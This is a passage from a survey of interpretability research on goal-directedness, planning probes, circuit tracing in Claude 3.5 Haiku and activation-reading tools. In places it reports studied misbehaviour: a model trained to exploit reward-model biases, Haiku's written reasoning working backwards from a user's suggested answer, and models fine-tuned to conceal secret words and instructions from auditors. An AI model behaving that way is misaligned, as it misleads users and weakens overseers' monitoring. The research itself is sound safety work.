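They do not want only perfect agents to count, so they need to know how an imperfect optimiser would behave. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the agent beyond its level of success. They pick whichever of these policies best predicts the real behaviour, and subtract what someone would achieve by guessing at random. In symbols, the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π towards a utility function U is

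MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E [ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here d is the decision the agent makes, s is what it observes, n is the number of options it has, and π′ ranges over the most random policies. The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and E averages over its actual behaviour.

Suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese on one side and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best π′ also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

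A mouse that went away from the cheese 80% of the time would also get 0.19, because the measure counts consistently bad optimisers as well as good ones. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance would distinguish the two mice.

The measure handles the pinball example well. If nothing a system does can affect the utility, its MEG is zero, so an outcome that would have happened anyway doesn't count as evidence that the system is goal-directed.

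The researchers tested MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, MEG fell towards zero, as expected. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges and examined agents that were optimal for each version. MEG towards the true goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when they let the method search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true goal did.

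MEG is designed to measure prediction, not mechanism. The three walkers on the open grid would all get the same score because they take the same steps. A MEG score also applies only to the conditions in which researchers measure it. In the CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" assign the same utility to the same outcomes, so they would score equally. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early decision takes them to different places. They also warn that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. For example, any agent without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. They expect that methods that examine the inside of the network could avoid some of these problems,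 if such methods become practical.

### Looking for goal-directedness in activations

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, offer a definition that is easier to compute and can use a network's activations. It compares three ways of generating a policy. The first is to choose a policy at random. The second is to choose a random reward function and find a nearly optimal policy for it. The third does the same with a *sparse* reward function, which gives rewards in only a few situations, so a good policy has to look further ahead.

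The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, with the more goal-directed method on top:

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

If both methods are equally common, G equals p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that someone optimised the policy π for a reward. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate p. If the classifier estimates p at 0.8, the estimate of G is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

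The researchers first generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue for identifying optimised policies was whether a policy kept the agent in the same state. Optimised policies did this less often and kept more other states within reach.

They then fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. To mimic sparse and dense rewards, they took the training signal from one random token in each text, from ten tokens, or from all of them. A classifier was trained to distinguish the sparse copies from the dense ones by their activations. It still ranked the three kinds in the right order for copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems.

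This shows that activations carry a trace of how the model was trained. It is a trace of goal-directedness only if the analogy between learning from one token and pursuing a distant reward holds, which the experiment does not test. The classifier also doesn't identify a goal, so it predicts no end state, and nobody changed the activations to see what effect they have. Xu and Rivera describe the definition as "agnostic about the agent's internal structure" and their results as preliminary.

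### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model could fit equally well.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are technical. In a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so nobody can distinguish it from looking for cheese. The same is true if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. But MEG is zero in such cases, which only means that the behaviour is no evidence of a goal. They accept that such problems are easy to fix.

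Their objection about detail is much stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not run if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. Any goal can be made more specific by adding a condition, and there is no general way to tell which version the mouse has. CliffWorld is a clear example, because the more specific version fit better there.

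Another objection is that the measure assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the agent's strategy. If two mice compete for the cheese and watch each other, one may bluff by moving away from it. Each mouse then has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

Looking inside a system for its goals also has problems, according to Rajcic and Søgaard. Two systems may pursue the same goal in completely different ways, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse can be searching for cheese while representing only "something yellow". The maze agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line is a similar case.

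To support the point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to predict from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The probes did no better than chance, but I would not put much weight on this result.

Sorting points into classes is hardly a goal. One could tell the networks apart by running them on points that the two tasks classify differently, so the weights determine the task even though these probes could not detect it. Xu and Rivera also used activations from copies of a single model, which are easier to compare than the weights of separately trained networks.

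Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to one reply, that measures of goals may remain useful even if goals are elusive in theory, provided that users state their assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues had already made a similar point, that MEG measures the evidence a chosen set of variables provides. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* instead proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal.

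Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe agents in realistic simulations than measure their goals. But CoinRun was also a simulation, and observing the agent there revealed nothing about its goal until researchers moved the coin. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument does show that "the agent wants the coin" is an incomplete claim. To make it testable, researchers have to say which changes the prediction should hold under, such as a new position or colour for the coin.

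### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour and internal states in the same agent. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a complete text map of a grid and asked it to move one step at a time to a goal square, in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes.

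The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on habits such as "go right".

They then added keys.

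- **A key that the agent needs.** A locked door blocked the way. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.
- **A useless key.** With the door gone, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.
- **A useless key on one of two equally short routes.** The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

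The description "it is trying to reach the goal square" predicts the end state very well in the first two tasks and less well in the third, but it does not predict the detours. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the detours come from training text, where keys usually mean progress in a game.

To see what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to predict what was in each square from activations just before the model began its written reasoning. A small neural network was about 70% accurate, and 75.7% at best, while a linear probe was only 39.1% accurate on the same grids. The decoded maps usually included the agent and the goal, but they also marked several neighbouring squares and showed walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, the best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was off by less than two steps on average. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% when the activations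 came from after the reasoning.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model acted on these maps. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal for the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the mistakes come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

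The real grid predicted about 87% of the moves, more than the decoded map did. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, at least 60% were right on the real grid. This suggests that the probe missed information that the model used. The fit improved when the researchers accepted moves that were optimal for any of several likely positions of the agent and the goal. But some improvement was inevitable, because accepting more positions makes more moves count as optimal.

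The researchers also trained a decoder to read the next ten moves from the activations all at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% using activations from before it. The earlier activations were better for longer plans, but only 7.3% of the decoded plans had the first five moves right. Random guessing would achieve 0.1%, though that baseline is easy to beat because routes on a grid often continue in a straight line.

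The interventions were less encouraging. The researchers took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and copied them into the original run. When they did this at a single layer, the model's move never changed in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change the move, but this is unsurprising because it replaces everything the model has computed about the grid. The study therefore shows that the model has rough information about position and plans, but not how it uses that information to choose a move.

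### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

Researchers have made much more progress on a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network, called a DRC, runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a search procedure, but it solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move, which suggests that it plans.

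In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for plans. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and another predicted whether the player would later arrive and from which direction. Each probe received only that square's activations and had 160 parameters, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. Both predicted far better than similar probes that were given the board instead of the activations.

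When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. They show which box will go to which target and by what route, which is much more than the end state. As the network computes, the routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and some disappear when a wall turns out to be in the way. The predictions improved when the network had five extra steps of computation, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports the same effect.

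To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

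| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | With random patterns | Box takes the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters because random patterns sometimes worked too. In the first layer, the box intervention beat them by only 25 percentage points. The third-layer results are hard to explain unless the network acts on the plans. Bush and colleagues inferred the search procedure from watching the arrows, so their account of how the network makes the plans was still an interpretation.

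### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the procedure from the weights of another DRC network. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. Many of them have a simple meaning. For example, if a "box down" channel is strongly active at a square, the network plans to push a box down from there. Researchers can therefore read the plan directly from the channels, without a probe.

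The network builds a plan in roughly four steps.

1. It activates a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Fixed patterns of weights extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase it, so that another path can develop.
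4. If two directions compete at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Separate long-term channels store a move for later if another box has to cross the same square first.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by interfering with them. When they removed the weights that make directions compete, two rival plans stayed active together. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They also used the account to extend the network's abilities. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4. Someone who knew only the network's goal would not have known to change those weights.

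Changing the channels also controlled the next move better than changing the probes' patterns did. The success rate was 86.3% with the box channels and 82.5% with a box probe. For the player's own movements, it was 53.2% with the channels and 20.7% with a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The network generally takes shorter routes, but its path channels do not record how long a route is. Short routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes. Because the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, an observer who saw the network take short routes would say that it wants to finish quickly. Saying that it wants the shortest route predicts its behavior well on ordinary levels but is wrong about what the network compares.

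Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network settles a debate about whether *mesa-optimisers* exist, meaning trained systems that pursue a goal through their own internal reasoning. The network is a good candidate because it builds, evaluates and discards plans. The researchers acknowledge that their explanation is partial, and they could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Disrupting the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%, but doing the same to the other 37 still reduced it by 10.5%. They also set aside one part of the network's memory as unimportant, although replacing it with its average reduced performance by about 21%.

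## Tracing the steps inside large language models

Many channels in the Sokoban network have one plain meaning, but the parts of a commercial language model are harder to interpret, so researchers first have to construct parts that they can read. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. When given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". According to them, it first works out that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Getting from the model's activations to this explanation takes several steps, each of which loses information or relies on an assumption.

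### From activations to features

Features usually span many neurons, perhaps because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to separate the concepts again. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. In the notation of *What is the functional role of SAE errors*,

a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x_D d_D + ε.

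Here a is the activation, each d is a feature, each x is that feature's level of activity, and ε is the error, the part of a that the features do not reproduce. Training penalises large errors and the use of many features at once, so nearly every x is zero on a given text.

This step leaves out ε and assumes that activations really are sums of such patterns. The size of ε is easy to measure, but it is harder to check what a feature means. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, and they can get it wrong. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, that they mistakenly labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They found the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Researchers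 can't run the same check on a feature about, say, refusing a request, because nobody can list every input.

### A substitute that researchers can read

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the features at one layer produce those at the next. A multilayer perceptron lies between them, and each feature is spread over many of its neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this problem with the *transcoder*, which receives the same input as the perceptron and predicts its output using only a few features. Researchers can replace the perceptron with the transcoder and calculate the effect of one feature on another by simple multiplication.

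The change from sparse autoencoders to transcoders is bigger than it seems, because a sparse autoencoder only describes a model's activations, whereas a transcoder does a computation of its own and can get the right output by the wrong method. Chris Olah of Anthropic admits that he underrated this change at the time (Olah 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*).

Ameisen and colleagues used *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features read from one layer and can write to all the later ones. They replaced the network's perceptrons with these transcoders and called the result the *replacement model*.

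| Largest transcoder for each model | Small test model, 18 layers | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

On the small test model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident. Even so, an explanation of the replacement model would often explain a different answer from the one the original gave.

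To explain one particular answer, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model for that prompt. They calculate its error at each point and add it back as an *error node*, which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed. The corrected model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

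Fixing attention and adding error nodes can both hide the steps researchers want to understand. With attention fixed, they can follow information from one token to another but can't see why the model moved it. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, they traced the answer "B" back to the letter B among the options but couldn't see how the model had picked out 1945. In another case, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

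### From a graph to a sentence

The next step is to draw an *attribution graph* for the prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the weight

A = a × w,

where a is the activity of the source and w is the strength of the connection. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for capitals and 1 from error nodes. A sixth of its input is then unexplained.

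Ameisen and colleagues summarise this in two scores. On a representative graph for the small model, the completeness score was 0.80, meaning that features and tokens supplied roughly four fifths of the input to the important nodes. The replacement score was only 0.61. It measures the influence that researchers can trace from the prompt to the output without meeting an error node, so it falls with every link in the path.

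Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers delete the least influential parts. This usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group the remaining features by hand. In one prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers treated them as one because only the initial D mattered there. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough.

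Researchers have to do some grouping because the features tend to be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. But researchers choose the groups themselves, and they assume that the differences within a group don't matter for the prompt they are studying. They also introduce English verbs at this stage, using a sentence like "The model works out that Dallas is in Texas" as a label for the arrows between two hand-made groups.

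To test the result, the researchers turn a group of features down or up in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's arrows. They fix the labels and groups before measuring anything. The test has two weaknesses. The intervention holds the layers up to a certain point at preset values, so some of the predicted effects are bound to appear. The researchers also tended to try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

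"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its method gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases are the successes, and according to the paper, even these cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Dallas and Sacramento

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, and the Texas and "say a capital" features both promote "Austin". When the researchers turned down the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals.

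They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the matching features for California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they turned the Texas features down and the California features up, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This swap is close to those that causal abstraction requires, and it is good evidence for the narrow claim that these features carry the information "Texas". If the claim is true, the model should produce one particular word out of a vocabulary of many thousands, and it did. The swap alone doesn't rule out that the California features stand for "the answer is Sacramento", which would have given the same result, but the other interventions make this unlikely. Turning down the "say a capital" group made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital, so the model seems to represent the state and the request for its capital separately.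 Moving the California features into a question about, say, a state's governor would be a more direct test.

The swap is much weaker evidence of how the model answers geography questions in general. Even on this prompt, the graph also has arrows straight from Dallas to Austin, alongside the two-step route. Some swaps with places that aren't US states worked only when the researchers turned the new features up further, so the Texas features may not be a general slot for "the region in question".

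### A planned rhyme

In another experiment, Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme when it got to the end of that line.

- When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".
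- Suppressing both words and adding a "green" feature changed the last word only if they did it at the line break. At other tokens it had no effect.
- The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which leads up to the rabbit.
- In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

Researchers later reproduced the rhyme finding with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text.

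The narrow claim from the couplet experiments is that the model's state at the line break represents candidate words for the end of the next line, and that these candidates influence the words leading up to it. Each part can be tested separately. Saying that "the model plans" implies more, for instance that it compares candidates on their merits, drops a plan that isn't working, and does both in other kinds of writing. Researchers have observed a Sokoban network dropping a route when it met a wall, but the couplet experiments didn't look for anything similar.

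The evidence for the general claim that the model plans words ahead is also thinner. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words, which makes the claim hard to confirm or refute. The 70% figure shows that an injected word can direct the line, but not that a planned word normally does. Only the suppression experiments provide evidence about what the model normally does. The planned item may not be a specific word, since one of the printed lines with "rabbit" injected ends in "hare".

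According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two conditions in advance for saying that a model plans a rhyme. An internal state must predict the word before the model writes it, and that state must causally affect the word. The rabbit case meets both conditions. The conditions are modest, which is a reason to prefer them, as long as readers don't take "plans" to mean more than this.

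Claims about goals have the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one when they presented the same text without the dialogue format. Turning down this and related features cut the probability that the model would add a verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. Training had never directly rewarded adding such a verse.

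Putting chocolate in recipes was different, because training had rewarded it directly. Turning down the bias features still changed the recommended soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables, but ordinary recipe features contributed most to the choice of chocolate. "The model wants to please reward models" predicts both behaviours equally well, although adding chocolate is largely a habit.

### Adding 36 and 59

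To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses several routes at once. One route is approximate, with features that stand for things like "something near 36 plus something near 60" and "the sum is near 92". Another finds the exact last digit, using the memorised fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model answers 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The interventions fit this account fairly well. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

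The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year, which it can get by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This strongly supports the label, because the researchers had based it on plain arithmetic.

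It is less certain that "it uses a lookup table" correctly describes the whole method. Other researchers have found that language models store numbers along a helix and add them by something like the clock algorithm, but there is no helix in the attribution graphs. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations suggest why. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry, so it can "shatter" a smooth curve into many separate features. They also point out that a graph is an "execution trace" of one sum and doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

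### Whose mechanism is it?

All of these graphs describe the replacement model directly, and they describe Haiku only if the two models work alike. Olah built a tiny example in which the replacement works differently from the original. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately, with no special mechanism for any particular list. He trained a transcoder on this network, using data in which one list kept recurring. The transcoder learned a feature that detects that list and outputs the memorised answer, because training penalised activity and one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three.

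Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the original's response to small changes in the input, as well as its output. This removed the memorised feature in the example. He presents the result as very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable when several features share neurons.

More worryingly, cross-layer transcoders in particular can leave out steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a network whose two steps are known. The network first computes whether exactly one of a and b is on, and does the same for c and d, then checks whether both conditions hold. The transcoder reproduced the output on all 16 input combinations but left out the second step, going straight from the inputs to the answer. The sparsity penalty encourages this because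 letting an already active early feature write to later layers adds little to the penalty, whereas activating another feature later adds more.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each cover one layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into its first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show that the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in the single-layer version.

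This flaw only removes steps, so it can't account for the Texas step. It matters more when a graph has no intermediate steps, because the model may have memorised the answer or the transcoder may have skipped the reasoning.

Researchers answer the whole objection mainly by testing the graphs on the original model. For example, the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku, not its substitute. More systematic tests are less reassuring. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect) with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged increasingly over the following layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

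Olah also replies that a transcoder has to match the original model after every layer, which limits how far its method can differ from the original's. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory matches after every operation are probably the same program. This argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, which can compute in one layer what the original computes in several.

Critics from outside the field object to the vocabulary. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that substitutes of this kind import abstractions from the people who build them, who may then mistake those abstractions for the model's own. This is an obvious risk when researchers do the grouping by hand. A successful swap partly answers the objection, because the researchers chose the label "Texas" but could not choose the model's reply. Pafla and colleagues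 focus mainly on people who use chatbots at work, and they accept that substitutes can be valuable for analysis and debugging.

A plausible account of a model's steps is not necessarily correct. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tested an older method that predicts the properties of words from a model's internal representations. When they replaced each word's correct category ("dog" for "Labrador", for example) with a random one, the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They didn't test circuit tracing, but the same kind of control would be useful there.

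### What later work has improved

Anyone can now try the method on small open models, using libraries such as *circuit-tracer* and *CLT-Forge* (2026). The joint report says that several groups reproduced many of the original findings, although error nodes still often block the tracing. It also describes how researchers tuned the transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. The gap fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the replacement model predicted the original better without explaining it any better.

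Progress on the other weak points is uneven.

- **Attention.** Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists an update from April 2025 on attention, and the joint report mentions an extension of the graphs that takes attention into account. At the time of that report, nobody had reproduced it on open models.
- **Grouping.** *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes a way to cluster features with less human labour. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that also reads images, human experts still derive the final circuit.
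- **Faithfulness.** *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to an image generator. Its tests remove single features from the original generator and compare the effects with the graph, and the match is about as good as in the earlier work on language models.
- **Features that span layers.** Crosscoders are a related kind of dictionary, meant to find concepts that several layers build together. According to *fmxcoders*, the activity of a typical crosscoder feature depends on only one or two layers, and most of these features detect surface patterns such as digits.

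Two leading interpretability teams have put less emphasis on complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim to fully decompose models into interpretable parts, and now does more work that is useful for safety in the near term, as well as research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

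### The model's own account of its steps

Asking the model is an easier way to get a high-level description. After Haiku had answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had reached that answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how people are taught to add, but when the researchers traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same approximate and last-digit routes as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from text in which people describe it, and learned to add by a separate process.

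Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use it to reach the answer, but it can still be an inaccurate description of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got a final answer of 4. Haiku has no evident way to compute that cosine, but it wrote that the value was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The graph showed a path from the user's answer to the 0.8, and turning down the features for "4" or "divide by 5" made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's written reasoning reached those instead.

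In a similar problem with an easy square root, Haiku worked out the root correctly whatever the user suggested. Its written reasoning looks equally sound in both problems. When the user didn't suggest an answer, Haiku still wrote down a value for the cosine, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation, although Lindsey and colleagues say they could have missed one.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds on this idea by making a small attribution graph for each of several sentences in the written reasoning, to compare the text with the computation behind it. The comparison depends on a replacement model, so it is subject to that model's gaps.

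By late 2026, models were increasingly solving hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so there was often less text to compare. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. He gives this as a reason to inspect activations directly.

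## Descriptions of internal states written by other models

Circuit tracing needs people to label features and group them by hand. A newer approach gives most of that work to a second language model, which receives an activation and describes it in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the best-known version, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An NLA can turn an activation, which is a list of numbers, directly into a sentence about how the model represents the user. Researchers then have to work out whether the sentence accurately describes the activation or only sounds right.

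### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and predicts the original activation. If the prediction is close, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation.

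Training has two stages.

1. **Warm start.** An untrained copy has never met an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. To get round this, the researchers cut off texts at random points and record the activation at the last token. They also ask Claude Opus 4.5 to write down what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to turn the activations into these summaries, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Opus 4.5 sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses.
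2. **Joint training.** The verbaliser writes new descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones from which the reconstructor recovers the activation most accurately. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its style after the warm start.

For an activation h and its description z, both models try to reduce the average squared error,

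L = E ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE),

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

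Neither formula rewards a description for being true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became gibberish while the FVE went up. The finished verbalisers don't seem to use a private code, since paraphrasing their descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their points lowered the FVE only slightly.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples whose answers they already knew. Some questions concerned the instructions the model had received, others asked whether a statement was true, and others asked for the words just before or after the activation. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's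 own internal state h, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

One test uses "Taboo" models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models followed an encoded instruction that they would not reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so this is impressive generalisation. However, an auditor who relied on it to find a secret word would be wrong about four times in five.

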